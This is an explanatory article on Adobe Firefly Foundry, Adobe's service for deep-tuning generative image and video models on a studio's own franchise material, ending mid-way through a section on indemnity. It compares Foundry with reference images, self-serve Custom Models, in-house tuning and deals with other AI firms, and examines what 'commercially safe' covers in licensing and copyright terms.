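# Adobe Firefly Foundry and the tuning of AI models on a studio's own content

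## What Adobe launched and who it is for

Adobe Firefly Foundry is a service from Adobe, the American company behind Photoshop and Premiere, whose engineers retrain its generative AI models on material that a customer owns. A film studio might hand over the designs, stills, footage and sound of one franchise and receive a private model that produces new pictures, video, audio, 3D objects and vector graphics (drawings made of lines and curves that stay sharp at any size) in keeping with that franchise. Adobe starts from its Firefly models. It also gives that name to the website where people use them, defining Firefly as "both a standalone website and a family of models".

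Adobe announced Firefly Foundry to businesses in October 2025 and offered it to film and television companies in January 2026. Its most prominent user is The Walt Disney Company. Adobe (2026) announced a multi-year alliance with Disney on 9 November 2026. The service is unrelated to Foundry, the visual effects software company whose programs many of the same studios use.

### Generative models and training

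A generative model is a program that makes new content from an instruction, usually a written description called a prompt. It turns a prompt into a picture using a very large set of numbers, called parameters, rather than rules someone wrote for drawing a horse or any other subject. A model often has billions of parameters, and changing them changes the picture it makes from the same prompt.

Training sets a model's parameters. In the most common method for images, a computer takes a captioned picture, covers it with random noise and has the model estimate the noise. The estimate is poor at first. The computer measures the error, adjusts the parameters to make the next estimate slightly better, and repeats this with many millions of pictures. To make a new image, the trained model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt at each step. Video models work similarly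 but must also keep things consistent from one frame to the next.

An image model mostly learns general patterns from its training pictures, such as that horses have four legs and shadows fall away from the light. It does not search an archive of those pictures, although it can sometimes reproduce one almost exactly. It depicts things well if they appeared often in training with clear captions, and produces a plausible guess if they appeared rarely or never.

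The first, broad round of training takes a great deal of computing. Fine-tuning is a second round that needs less, in which an engineer trains the finished model further on a small, specific set of examples, say twenty drawings of one character. Because the model already has the general ability, a little extra training can shift its output towards the new subject. Adobe sells a self-serve form of this as Custom Models. For Foundry, it claims to go deeper by resuming the base model's original training with the customer's material added, which it calls deep tuning.

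### What a general model cannot do for a franchise

Suppose a studio owns an animated fox with a notch in the left ear and a green scarf with five stripes. A general model asked for that fox will produce a fox in a green scarf, but the notch may switch ears and the number of stripes may change from one picture to the next. Even a long prompt can't convey how this particular fox runs. Animators call a drawing "on-model" when it matches the character's approved design, and somebody has to redraw any picture that doesn't, even if it is close.

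Firefly's main selling point, its licensed training data, makes the problem worse. Pulliam-Moore's *Adobe is developing ‘IP-safe’ gen AI models for the entertainment industry*, published in The Verge, reports that Adobe trained its general models solely on material it had bought the rights to use, and that they struggled with the fine details of clients' properties. One would expect this of models that were never trained on the official artwork. Hannah Elsakr, the Adobe vice president in charge of Foundry, told The Verge that companies such as Disney and the home-improvement chain The Home Depot had asked for models covering several products and characters at once, together with "the physics of how those characters move".

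A model trained on pictures gathered wholesale from the internet might do better with a famous character, because its training data would include a mix of official stills, fan drawings and bootleg merchandise. But the data would also include everyone else's characters, so a studio using the model has to worry that its own character will come out looking like a competitor's. *Adobe expands Firefly Foundry AI with major film deals* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes studios and agencies under growing scrutiny over rights management, provenance and copyrighted works in training data.

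Studios also worry that their own work will leak out through the tool. Kent Keirsey, who founded the image-generation startup Invoke, said in 2024 that creative teams had used AI mostly for inspiration because they "have not felt comfortable sharing or uploading proprietary content" to consumer products. The remark appears in The Letter Two's *Adobe AI Foundry Builds Custom Generative Models for Brands*.

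Adobe designed Foundry to address both fears. The licensed base model is meant to settle the fear of copying others. To address the fear of losing control, Elsakr promised in VentureBeat's *Adobe Foundry wants to rebuild Firefly for your brand* that Adobe keeps the customer's material separate and will "never take that back into the base model". These assurances come from the seller, so a studio would want to see them in the contract.

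### October 2025: a product for brands

Adobe introduced Firefly in March 2023, at first for still images and text effects. Video and audio models followed, and in 2024 and 2025 the company began offering other firms' models inside its apps, according to *Firefly has evolved* (Moltenbrey, 2026). Adobe launched the retraining service on 20 October 2025 as "Adobe AI Foundry". Eight days later, at its MAX conference in Los Angeles, it presented the service as Adobe Firefly Foundry, the name it has used since.

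Adobe's MAX announcement (2025) lists image, video, audio, vector and 3D as Foundry's outputs, but not text. Early coverage was a little confused about this. SiliconANGLE's *Adobe’s AI Foundry service lets companies create branded versions* (2025) called the Firefly models "large language models", which generate text, and The Letter Two included text among the outputs.

Adobe aimed its October pitch mainly at marketing departments. It cited its own study, in which marketers expected demand for content to grow more than fivefold in two years, and discussed brand campaigns and keeping every new asset faithful to a product line. Entertainment was a smaller part of the pitch, though the list of uses included "media production workflows". The early users were The Home Depot and Walt Disney Imagineering, which designs Disney's theme parks. VentureBeat called them customers, while The Letter Two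 described them as brands testing the service. The difference matters because little else was known about who had bought it.

Liz Miller, an analyst at Constellation Research, told SiliconANGLE that the service would suit large enterprises with heavy needs across several media. She named Disney, Netflix and Paramount as examples of such companies, not as buyers. Forrester's *Adobe’s Firefly Foundry Reveals A Creative Technology Split Screen* (2025) came to a similar view of the market and pointed out how far Adobe was departing from the trend. Amazon, Canva, Google and the advertising group WPP had all been launching self-service tools, while Adobe was offering a team of people.

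Also on 28 October, Adobe (2025) announced with Google Cloud that Foundry customers would be able to customize Google's models with their own data. In the MAX release, Adobe says only that Foundry models "can be built on top of" Firefly. A Foundry model is therefore not necessarily based on Firefly, and a studio that has chosen the service for its licensed base model should ask which base model it is getting.

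### January 2026: the offer to film and television

On 22 January 2026 Adobe launched Foundry for the film and television industry, timing the announcement to the Sundance Film Festival, the main American showcase for independent film. Adobe had already introduced the product at MAX the previous October, as TechRadar's *Think AI is just for deepfakes?* correctly noted, though No Film School's *Adobe Continues Its Double Down on AI With Launch of Firefly Foundry* treated it as new.

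Adobe promoted its ties to Sundance around the launch. Two days earlier, Adobe (2026) had said that 85% of Sundance filmmakers used its tools and had publicized nearly $10 million for its Film & TV Fund. Its festival events, scheduled for 23 to 25 January (Adobe, 2026), included speakers from two of the new Foundry partners.

The January announcement added little technical detail. Adobe again promised models "deeply tuned" on a customer's franchise and again listed images, video, audio, 3D and vector graphics as their outputs. The new term was "omni-models", for tuned models that produce several of these media. Adobe did not explain whether one model produces all five or the customer receives a set of models under one name. In October, Elsakr had described starting from "our image model or a video model", which sounds more like a set. In the announcement, Adobe also said the models have "a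 complete understanding" of a franchise's creative universe, but offered no test or measurement in support.

Adobe says it makes a Foundry model by taking a base model it has already trained on many other works and training it further on the client's material. Pulliam-Moore was therefore wrong to write in The Verge that Foundry models are trained only on material the client has the rights to. Even a large studio's catalogue would be too narrow on its own to train a model that must also generate everyday things such as rain, crowds and kitchen furniture.

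What January did add was a list of uses in the order of a production's life, and beyond it:

- **Short social content.** Studios could put out more clips for online audiences, with additional characters and story arcs.
- **Physical venues.** The model could supply material for digital displays and mobile apps in amusement parks and pop-up attractions.
- **Early visualization.** Directors and storyboard artists could show more exactly what they have in mind before shooting. Adobe calls this "fixing in Pre", a play on the old set-side promise to fix it in post.
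- **Options on set.** A director could look at alternatives for the shot list as filming goes on. Adobe also promised faster handling of dailies, the raw footage from each day's shoot.
- **Post-production fixes.** Editors and effects artists could pick up missing shots, correct scenes and polish final frames without paying for reshoots.

These uses place very different demands on a model. A storyboard panel only needs to be clear to the director of photography. A corrected final frame has to match the lens, grain and light of the photographed frames on either side of it, so that a cinema audience doesn't notice the change. Sorting dailies is not a task for an image generator, and Adobe did not explain which part of Foundry would do it. Adobe also did not name a film or series in which anyone had already used the service for any of the five purposes.

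### The partners

Adobe's partners included three talent agencies: Creative Artists Agency (CAA), United Talent Agency (UTA) and William Morris Endeavor (WME). Adobe also named B5 Studios and Promise Advanced Imagination, two young studios that build AI into their productions. MediaPost identifies B5's founder, Sean Bailey, as Disney's former head of film production. The other partners were Cantina Creative, a design and visual effects house, and the directors David Ayer, who made *Suicide Squad*, and Jaume Collet-Serra, who made *Black Adam* and *Jungle Cruise*. Wonder Studios, Parsons School of Design and the Whistling Woods film school formed a separate group that agreed to work with Adobe on research, teaching materials and curriculum.

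The partners are well known, but they are a strange group for this product. In October Adobe had described Foundry models as trained on "entire catalogs of existing IP", yet most of these partners do not hold large film libraries. Agencies represent people who make films, effects houses generally work on pictures that belong to their clients, and directors of studio features do not usually own them. The list of film partners did not include the big rights holders, for whom the service seems designed. Disney was present only through its theme-park designers, whom Adobe mentioned separately alongside The Home Depot and the Saudi AI company HUMAIN.

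The announcement also didn't specify what each partner had agreed to do. Lagonsin's headline refers to "major film deals", but Adobe gave no sums, projects or dates. The partners' own statements are the best clue, and they vary in commitment. Jamie Byrne, the president of Promise, spoke of integrating Foundry into the company's workflow. Bryan Lourd, who runs CAA, looked forward to bringing the tools to the agency's clients. Collet-Serra made no commitment, saying only that the models "can support us in finding new, efficient ways to operate".

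Adobe still has good reasons to want them. Lagonsin notes that agencies increasingly negotiate how AI may affect actors and writers, including the use of a performer's face and voice, and a tool the agencies distrust will be hard to use on any large production. Byrne made a related point about confidence, saying that Promise's co-producers, clients and distributors want to know how a film used generative AI. The January list is better evidence that Adobe is trying to win acceptance in Hollywood than that studios are retraining models on their back catalogues.

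### How the service works

In a post for Adobe, Elsakr described Foundry as available to "select enterprise customers". Filmmakers cannot download it, and TechRadar found that getting access started with a button for requesting more information. No Film School wrote that the offer did not sound meant for "regular filmmakers or video editors".

Adobe also assigns applied scientists and forward-deployed engineers to work alongside these customers' creative teams. They study the franchise's visual language, help decide what the model should be for, and run the training. Elsakr told VentureBeat that the arrangement is like an advisory service, and that Adobe does the rebuilding itself because large companies' needs are so complex. This suits studios because few have staff who could retrain a video model, but it also leaves them reliant on Adobe for much of the technical judgment about their own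 models.

Adobe divides the process into four stages on its product page:

1. **Assessment.** Adobe's team looks at the customer's business needs, production workflows and intellectual property.
2. **Model training and workflow design.** The team trains the private model on the customer's material and works out how artists will use it.
3. **Testing and validation.** The two sides check that the output is good enough and follows the brand's guidelines.
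4. **Integration and deployment.** Adobe connects the finished model to its own products and to the customer's other systems.

The steps don't follow a strict order. Elsakr's post describes repeated rounds of reviewing output and tuning again, and includes checking the supplied material as part of the process. Models can keep changing after delivery as the customer adds new designs or campaigns.

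A central dashboard lets the customer follow a model's development, test its output and decide who in the company may use it. Artists reach the model through programs they may already use, including Photoshop, Premiere and the Firefly app. This is a practical advantage over a model from a company with no editing software, which the studio has to connect to its programs itself.

Along with the October launch, Adobe brought in the team from Invoke, Keirsey's company, which began as an open-source project in 2022 and raised $3.8 million in seed funding. Invoke's work fit Foundry closely, since in 2024 it had launched a platform on which businesses could run image models trained on their own property. The Letter Two reported the move as an acquisition at an undisclosed price, while Adobe said only that the team "has joined" Foundry in its MAX release.

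On 16 March 2026, Adobe and NVIDIA, the dominant maker of AI chips, announced a partnership covering much of Adobe's product range (Adobe, 2026). Adobe said it would use NVIDIA's hardware, software libraries and open models to make Foundry's private models "faster, higher-performing and more flexible" in all five media. The companies would also plan jointly how to sell the service to large customers. They gave no figures for the expected gain in speed or quality. According to the cautionary text at the end of the release, the agreement is non-binding and Adobe might not conclude a final contract "on favorable terms or at all". The June 2026 version of Adobe's product page nevertheless presents the partnership as established and adds "immersive formats" to the list of what Foundry models can make.

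## Choosing between reference images, a self-serve custom model and Foundry

A studio can get pictures of its own characters without Foundry. Its artists can attach a few reference pictures to each request they send to an ordinary model. It can also train one of Adobe's self-serve Custom Models, tune a model with its own engineers, or make a deal with another AI company. Adobe publishes the price of its self-serve tools. Foundry, in-house tuning and private deals have no public price, but they almost certainly cost far more because they all need specialists.

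### Reference images and Elements

A reference image is a picture that an artist attaches to a prompt as a guide. To show the fox with the notched ear asleep in a rowing boat, the artist might attach a front view, a side view and a close-up of the striped scarf. The model uses them for that one result without changing its parameters, so the artist has to attach them again next time.

Using reference images takes minutes and costs no more than ordinary image generation. PetaPixel's *Adobe Now Sells Firefly Plans but Photographers Don’t Need Them Yet* (2025) put the cheapest Firefly plan at $9.99 a month, an introductory price that Adobe planned to raise.

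In November 2026, the AI video company Runway added two general image models, according to its *Product Updates & Changelog*. Kling 4.0 Image takes up to 10 reference pictures and Minimax H3 Image takes up to 16. Adobe requires at least 10 pictures to train a Custom Model, so an artist can now use the same set both as references and as training data, and compare the results.

The method is weakest on anything the pictures leave out. If every picture shows the fox from the front, the model has no reference for the tail, and a still picture can't show how the fox runs. Sixteen pictures are also few for a scene with three characters, their costumes and a particular kitchen. Some systems can add movement to a single picture. One listed among Runway's *Research Papers* in July 2026 turns an image of a person or cartoon mascot into a character that talks on screen in real time, with matching lips,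 gaze and head movements. However, animating a talking head is much easier than animating a chase through a wood.

On a long project, different artists will attach different pictures and get slightly different versions of the fox. Adobe's remedy is Elements, a Firefly feature for saving characters, locations and objects and reusing them in later generations. When Adobe (2026) announced Elements in June, only people admitted from a waitlist could use it. Adobe described it as a place for things users have "already created", so a studio with decades of official drawings would need to check whether it can load those too.

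A studio may also have legal reasons to avoid a model that handles references well. MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the model that takes 16 pictures, is one that Disney, NBCUniversal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued for copyright infringement, as reported in TheWrap's *What Happened to Lionsgate’s Splashy Plan to Make AI Movies With Runway?*

### Custom Models

With a Custom Model, the artist supplies the pictures once, and Firefly is trained on them before anyone writes a prompt. Adobe asks for 10 to 30 JPG or PNG files that all show the same character or style. The Decoder reported that Adobe had optimized the feature for illustration styles, characters that appear in several scenes, and photographic looks.

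According to Adobe's *How to train Firefly Custom Models*, a help page updated in August 2026, Firefly captions the pictures the artist uploads and scores the whole set from 1 to 100 on how well it suits training. Adobe recommends improving any set that scores below 85, for example by replacing a picture whose style doesn't match the others. Training takes a few hours, and the artist can then test the model before sharing it.

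Much of the artist's work is separating a character's permanent features from its temporary ones. The notch in the fox's ear belongs in the model's tags, but a lantern the fox happens to be carrying doesn't. Adobe's *Best practices for training custom models* also advises removing distractions from the pictures, such as a hat the character doesn't always wear. If the hat is in every picture, the model may well treat it as part of the head.

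A self-serve custom model costs little to train and use. Adobe charges 500 credits to train a model and 20 for each image generation, so training costs as much as 25 generations. The credits come from the monthly allowance in the customer's existing plan. According to Adobe's *Train Firefly Custom Models (beta)*, each generation returns two images. The feature is open to individuals on paid Creative Cloud plans and to some teams, depending on the country. Large companies get a separate version with more security and sharing controls.

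The limit of one concept per model is a bigger problem for a film than for a single illustration. Adobe recommends separate models for different characters, styles and color palettes, so a film with forty characters would need at least forty models. Artists choose a custom model from a menu, so to put the fox and a badger in the same shot, they would probably have to generate the animals separately, combine them in Photoshop and paint in the shadows where they touch.

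Custom Models also produce only still images. An artist can use one as the starting frame for Firefly's image-to-video tool, but the video model wasn't trained on the fox, so the notch may disappear when the fox turns its head.

Adobe doesn't allow further training of a finished Custom Model. If the designer changes the scarf, the artist has to train a new model on updated pictures. The artist presumably also has to retrain when Adobe improves Firefly itself. Digital Camera World's *Adobe Firefly can now learn and replicate your own personal art style* reported that the public beta used Firefly Image Model 4 and that Adobe planned to move to Image Model 5. Each retraining takes a few hours and 500 credits, which is inconvenient for one character and much more so for forty.

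### Foundry

An Adobe Custom Model learns one concept from images. VentureBeat reported at the launch that a Foundry model learns many concepts and works across several media. The fox, the badger, their village and the sound of its mill could all go into one Foundry project.

Elsakr told VentureBeat that some companies would keep three versions of Firefly: a Foundry model for most projects, Custom Models for single concepts, and the base model for teams that want less corporate knowledge in the results. The base model could be useful to a studio inventing the world of a new film, because a model trained heavily on one franchise is likely to pull new ideas towards that franchise. Elsakr runs Foundry, which may explain her view that it should handle most projects.

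Adobe charges for Foundry by usage and publishes no price list. Forrester reported that the price reflects the scope of the project, the number of experts and the timeline. A studio should therefore expect to pay for Adobe's staff as well as for the images it generates. Separate quotes for the two would be useful, because a high charge per image can cancel the savings that justified the project.

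Forrester viewed Foundry favorably, arguing that demand for output faithful to a brand was high and that most vendors offered only "surface-level solutions". It thought Foundry would suit media companies, retailers and makers of packaged goods, which need the same characters and styles across many channels. It also saw value in Foundry's human involvement, at a time when Meta's Mark Zuckerberg was promising advertisers that they would only have to provide payment and Meta would do the rest.

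Forrester's post appeared a week after Adobe's MAX conference and cited no test of a Foundry model, so it is best read as a judgment on Adobe's strategy. Its point about strategy is fair. The self-serve tools it lists are mostly for small and midsize businesses and simpler jobs at large ones. They include Adobe's own GenStudio and Express, so Adobe is selling to both ends of the market.

A studio has to commit to Foundry before it can see the results, whereas it can see a Custom Model's results the same day. Foundry also ties the studio to Adobe.

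### Tuning a model in-house

A studio with its own engineers can start from an open-weights model, whose developer has published the parameters for download. Engineers often tune such models with low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The artwork can stay on the studio's own computers, and the studio can retrain as often as it likes.

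In return, the studio takes on the work a vendor would have done. It needs engineers who can train an image or video model, chips to train it on, and software that artists are willing to use. Its lawyers also have to be comfortable with the original developer's training data, and it is often hard to find out what that data was.

Netflix took a different route to bringing the work in-house, buying InterPositive, a company founded by Ben Affleck, for an undisclosed sum in March 2026. TheWrap's *Netflix Acquires Ben Affleck's AI Production Startup* described tools that run on a model trained on a production's own dailies. According to Michigan Public (2026), Affleck said filmmakers could use the model to erase stunt wires, reframe a shot or fill in a missing one.

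InterPositive's approach needs much less from its training material than a franchise model does. A model that repairs shots in one film has to match that film's lenses, lighting and sets, and the dailies contain plenty of all three, but it doesn't have to create a new story for the lead character. A studio that mainly wants cheaper repairs could learn more from InterPositive than from Adobe's promise that Foundry will cover a whole creative universe.

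### Deals with other AI companies

Lionsgate tried something close to Foundry a year before Adobe launched it. *AI video startup Runway scores a first-of-its-kind deal* (Meyer, 2024) reports that in September 2024 the studio agreed to let Runway train a model on its catalog for Lionsgate's filmmakers to use. The catalog now holds more than 20,000 film and television titles. Runway would adapt its existing model and give only Lionsgate access to the result.

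A year later, TheWrap reported that the plan had run into trouble. Two people familiar with it said that a single model tuned on Lionsgate's catalog couldn't support large projects. One source added, "In fact, the Disney catalog is too small to create a model." Runway was starting from a model that had already learned from much more than Lionsgate's films, so the catalog's size is a surprising obstacle, though less so given what the studio hoped to do. Michael Burns, Lionsgate's vice chairman, had boasted that AI could turn one of its action franchises into an anime film in three hours.

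To make whole scenes, a model has to get muscles, lighting and physics right in almost any situation. An AI expert told TheWrap that this takes as much data as possible, and that even Google's Veo 3, with its far larger supply of video, struggled with lip sync. A studio's catalog adds little to this general ability, though it may be plenty to teach a model what one character looks like. The same limit should apply to Foundry. Tuning Firefly on the fox's films can teach it what the fox looks like, but if the base model is bad at showing animals running, the tuned model will probably be bad at showing the fox run.

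TheWrap's sources were anonymous and described video models as they were in 2025, and the models have improved since. Better technology is less likely to solve the rights problem. Lionsgate owns the *John Wick* films, but it wasn't clear that this let the studio train a model on Keanu Reeves's face without asking him.

The partnership has nonetheless lasted. When Lionsgate hired Kathleen Grace as its first AI chief, its executives spoke of "a really strong relationship" with Runway and said they were still experimenting (StreamTV Insider, *Lionsgate hires studio's first AI chief*). In June 2026, Runway announced that Lionsgate had bought a stake in the company and that the two would develop projects together (Runway, 2026). The first will be a series of short episodes based on existing Lionsgate properties. *Lionsgate Takes Equity Stake in Runway, Will Mine IP for AI-Generated Shorts* (Chitwood,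 2026) notes that the companies haven't said which ones.

In that announcement, Runway said the partnership had used its tools since 2024 for storyboards, early visualization and final frames. It didn't mention a model trained on the Lionsgate catalog, the project that first brought the companies together, although they are now closer than ever. The partnership hasn't convinced every investor. In August 2026 Anson Funds, an activist investor, argued that Lionsgate's shares fell whenever a new AI video model came out. It wanted the studio to prove the market wrong or sell itself, as Dina (2026) reported in *Lionsgate pushed to sell as market prices it as an AI loser*.

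Disney's deal with OpenAI was instead meant to let the public make short videos of Disney characters with Sora, OpenAI's video generator. In December 2025 Disney announced a three-year license covering more than 200 characters and plans to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. Catalog size hardly mattered for short fan clips. Disney also avoided the problem of actors' faces by licensing only animated, masked and creature characters and excluding performers' likenesses and voices.

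Careful licensing could not have protected Disney from OpenAI's decision to stop offering Sora. On 24 March 2026 OpenAI said it would discontinue the product and that the two companies were winding down their partnership, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gives the closing dates as 26 April for Sora's app and website and 24 September for the API, which other companies' software used to connect to Sora. It attributes the decision to a shift of resources towards more profitable work. Gizmodo's *Disney Says It Will Find Ways to Peddle Slop Elsewhere* (2026) noted that the deal ended three months after Disney announced it.

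Disney has since agreed to let TikTok creators use its properties, and in November 2026 it chose Adobe for its internal work. Creative Bloq's *Disney's AI deal with Adobe is raising eyebrows* suggested that the partnership might make sense because Adobe isn't a company like OpenAI or Google. Adobe makes its money from software for artists, so it has more reason than OpenAI did to keep an image and video business going. This gives studios some reason to be confident in Foundry's future, but doesn't guarantee it.

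Moonvalley, a startup that builds AI video models, seemed to have solved the rights problem by promising, like Adobe, to train only on licensed content. It raised $84 million in a funding round that included Creative Artists Agency, now one of Adobe's Foundry partners. On its *DIRECT EVERY DETAIL* page, Moonvalley claims that its model, Marey, is commercially safe and good enough for cinema screens.

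In June 2026 Reka (2026) announced that Moonvalley was joining forces with it to work on "physical AI", which includes robotics. Filmmaking isn't the new venture's stated purpose, so a studio considering Marey should ask who will keep improving it, and for how long.

### A break-even example

Tuning can pay for itself by raising the share of images that artists accept. Suppose, with invented figures, that making an image and having an artist review it costs $2. If the artist accepts 1 in 10 images from a general model, each usable image costs $20. If the artist accepts 1 in 3 from a Foundry model, each usable image costs $6, which saves the studio $14. A $1 million Foundry project would then pay for itself after about 71,400 usable images.

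*A director generated 3,229 AI shots to make one film* (Dean, 2026) reports that Kévin Mendiboure's short film *Catacombs* took 3,229 AI generations and 242 hours. Even if every generation were usable, a studio would have to make about 22 such films to reach 71,400 images.

Mendiboure's figures work out to about four and a half minutes per generation, so $2 per attempt would cover an artist's time at roughly $27 an hour, with nothing left for computing. Many studio artists cost more than that. If each attempt costs $10, a usable image costs $100 with the general model and $30 with the tuned one, and the project pays for itself after about 14,300 images. Tuning saves the most money where highly paid people spend a long time checking each result.

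The calculation is also sensitive to progress in general models. In the table, the cost of an attempt stays at $2 and the Foundry model's acceptance rate stays at 1 in 3.

| Images accepted from the general model | Cost per usable image | Saving with Foundry | Usable images needed to recover $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $20 | $14 | about 71,400 |
| 1 in 5 | $10 | $4 | 250,000 |
| 1 in 4 | $8 | $2 | 500,000 |
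| 1 in 3 | $6 | none | never |

When the general model's acceptance rate doubles from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5, a studio needs more than three times as many images to break even. The rate can rise partway through a project. A studio that uses 3,000 images a month would expect to recover its $1 million in about two years. If general models reach 1 in 5 after the first year, the studio will have saved only $504,000 by then. Saving $4 an image from that point, it would need almost three and a half more years to recover the rest.

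Adobe could retrain the Foundry model on a better version of Firefly, but that wouldn't fully restore the savings. If both models' acceptance rates double, the cost per usable image halves for each, and so does the difference between those costs. The project then needs about 143,000 images to recover its cost, before any charge for the retraining.

A studio should also compare Foundry with its best cheaper option, which may not be the general model. If a Custom Model of the fox already gets 1 image in 4 accepted, Foundry saves only $2 on each usable picture of the fox and must produce 500,000 of them to break even. An extra usage charge of 50 cents per attempt on the Foundry model raises the original break-even point from about 71,400 images to 80,000.

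The example covers only still images and leaves out anything the cheaper tools can't do. If a Foundry model can produce a moving fox that saves a week of animation, one shot may be worth more than thousands of stills. Adobe hasn't published a result that would let a studio estimate that value.

### When each choice makes sense

Reference images suit early design work, one-off requests and any project whose look is still changing. They are also a sensible first test for other projects. An artist can run fifty real requests from a current production with reference images and count how many results are usable. The studio can then replace the invented acceptance rate of 1 in 10 with its own.

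If one character or style accounts for most of the rejected images, a Custom Model is the obvious next step. It works best when the design is settled, the studio has at least ten consistent pictures, and it needs only still images. A children's publisher with one famous character, for example, may never need more than a Custom Model.

Foundry starts to make sense when a studio needs many characters together, in several media, for years. The studio also needs to expect tens of thousands of usable images, or have a video task valuable enough to justify the cost on its own. A single live-action film usually doesn't meet these conditions, but a long-running animated franchise that also supplies theme parks, games and merchandise fits them well, which helps explain Disney's interest.

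In-house tuning is better for a company that already employs machine-learning engineers and has material too sensitive to send to a vendor. It also works for narrow, repeated tasks, such as fixing shots from one production's dailies. The company has to keep engineers after they finish the first model, because somebody will need to replace it when a better base model appears.

A deal with another AI company is worth considering when that company's general model is clearly better at the job the studio cares about, or when the studio wants something Adobe doesn't offer, such as a public app for fans. Disney's experience with Sora suggests keeping the first commitment short and the production schedule independent of it. Lionsgate's deal with Runway was nonexclusive, so the studio could use other companies' tools when the custom model fell short.

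## Checking what "commercially safe" covers

Adobe's main argument for choosing its models over a rival's is that Firefly is "commercially safe". The phrase has no fixed legal meaning, so a studio's lawyers will want to check four things: whether Adobe had permission to use the base model's training data, whether a picture from the model can still infringe somebody's rights, who pays if it does, and which of the many models in Adobe's apps the promise covers. Adobe has published most of this information for Firefly, but much less for Foundry.

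### What Adobe trained Firefly on

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training data. Adobe's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers Firefly Image Model 5, released in October 2025. Adobe reports using more than 1 billion images, including photographs, illustrations and vector art, and somewhere between 10,000 and 1 million hours of stock footage. It lists these sources:

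| Source | What Adobe disclosed |
|---|---|
| Commercial licenses from rights holders or their representatives | Images and video, with no names |
| Private collections from other third parties | Images and video, with no names |
| Public datasets | Images from OpenImages v7 and other permissively licensed sets |
| Flickr, museum sites and educational sites | Limited amounts of public-domain images |
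| AI-generated data | Images made with Image Model 5 itself and an internal Adobe model |
| Customers' prompts and files | None |

Some of Firefly's training images were free, so The Verge's report that Adobe had bought the rights to all of the training material was not quite right. Free images carry their own risk, because anyone can post a picture on Flickr and label it public domain, even if they don't own it.

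The EU's form has a separate line for private collections of data that a developer obtained from, say, a data broker rather than under a license from the rights holders. Adobe answered yes on that line for both images and video. A studio should ask who owned this material and how Adobe checked.

Adobe's summary doesn't give the share of training content that came from each source. It also doesn't mention Adobe Stock, the company's marketplace for photographs, illustrations and footage, although Adobe's *Firefly FAQ* (2026) gives Stock as its example of licensed training content. The summary covers only an image model, so a studio that wants video, sound or 3D objects from Foundry needs the same information about the models that make them.

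Adobe's position is still much stronger than that of a company that copied pictures from across the web. In the summary, it states that it didn't use web crawlers or rely on the EU's exception for text and data mining, which lets developers copy works they can lawfully access unless the owner has objected. Adobe can mostly defend its training by citing a license, whereas most developers of image models have to rely on an exception or on the American doctrine of fair use.

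### The dispute over Adobe Stock

A license can grant only the rights that the licensor holds. In April 2024 Bloomberg's Rachel Metz and Brody Ford reported that Adobe had trained Firefly partly on pictures made with Midjourney, a rival image generator. Contributors had uploaded these to Adobe Stock, which accepts AI-generated work. Adobe said that about 5% of the pictures in the training set were AI-generated and that its moderators screened submissions for logos and recognizable characters.

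The EU summary doesn't show how much of this material is in Image Model 5's training data. Its question about AI-generated data covers only what the developer made or commissioned, so a contributor's Midjourney picture could be among the licensed images. If the share were still 5%, that would be at least 50 million pictures.

A contributor can license only whatever rights they hold in a Midjourney image, not the rights of the artists whose work Midjourney was trained on or of a studio whose character appears in the image.

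This is awkward for Adobe because Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in Los Angeles in June 2025, and Warner Bros. Discovery followed in September. The studios accused Midjourney of copying their films to train its models and of producing pictures of characters such as Darth Vader, the Minions and Batman on request. Midjourney has defended its training as fair use.

The lawsuits help explain the demand for licensed models. A studio that argues in court that training on its films without permission is illegal can hardly make its next film with a model trained that way, because the opposing lawyers would point out the inconsistency.

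Some Stock contributors object instead that they never expressly agreed to let Adobe train Firefly on their work. They had signed up to sell pictures, and some saw Adobe as using those pictures to build a competitor. Adobe says in its FAQ that it trains on Stock content "in accordance with Stock Contributor license agreements". It also pays contributors a yearly bonus based on how many of their images it used, according to the complaint in *Tanzer v. Adobe Inc* (2026), one of several lawsuits over Adobe's language models.

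Contributors can reasonably consider the bonus too small or the consent inadequate, even if Adobe has kept to the agreement. For a studio, this is more a reputational risk than a legal one, but it may matter if the studio's own artists are nervous about AI.

Artists have also complained about people uploading AI imitations of their work to Adobe Stock. Creative Bloq's *Is Adobe Firefly still a safe AI model* (2026) reports that Adobe took action but maintained that resemblance doesn't prove copying. Adobe says on a page about its approach to AI that it has overhauled Stock's moderation rules and made it easier to report pictures that imitate an artist's name or style.

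### Whether an output can still infringe

Licensed training data doesn't guarantee a safe output. A court hearing a copyright claim about a generated picture will compare the picture with the work it allegedly copies. If the two are too similar, the owner of the older work may have a good case even if Adobe paid for every photograph in the training set.

A model can learn a famous character from licensed pictures. The character may be on a child's T-shirt in a stock photograph, or in a fan's drawing uploaded under a free license. An artist can also describe the character closely in a prompt without using its name.

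Trademark law is stricter in one respect, because a company can infringe a logo without having copied it. The usual test is whether buyers are likely to be confused about who made or approved a product. People also have rights over the use of their own faces, and a photographer's license to Adobe may not cover every use.

Suppose a studio's tuned model draws the studio's animated fox perfectly, then fills in the kitchen around it with a soda can whose logo is close to a real brand's and, at the window, a badger that looks like another studio's badger. The studio owns the fox, so legal trouble is more likely to come from the can and the badger. Reviewers may miss both because they are concentrating on the fox.

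Adobe says it has safeguards before training, at the prompt and at the output to stop Firefly from producing infringing content. These should catch obvious cases, such as a prompt that names a well-known superhero, but a badger that only partly resembles an existing character is harder to catch.

Adobe is more careful in its contracts. Its *Generative AI Product Specific Terms* (2026) disclaim any warranty that outputs won't violate someone's rights and make the customer solely responsible for using them. When Adobe first offered to cover customers' legal costs, Futurism took the headline of its article, *The risk is never zero, hence why we offer indemnification*, from Adobe's explanation.

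Adobe's marketing language varies. A spokesperson told Creative Bloq that Adobe had "designed" Firefly to be commercially safe (*Adobe claims its AI tools are 'commercially safe', but does that stack up?*). Adobe's June 2026 product page states that Foundry models "are commercially safe", while a release that month used "commercially responsible". The differences shouldn't matter much to a studio, since none of these phrases specifies what Adobe will do if somebody sues.

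Tuning adds one more source of risk, the studio's own archive, which may contain work that other people own.

### Who pays if somebody sues

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses, in this case the cost of a lawsuit over something Firefly made. Adobe publishes several versions of its indemnity, and the amount covered depends heavily on how the customer bought the software.

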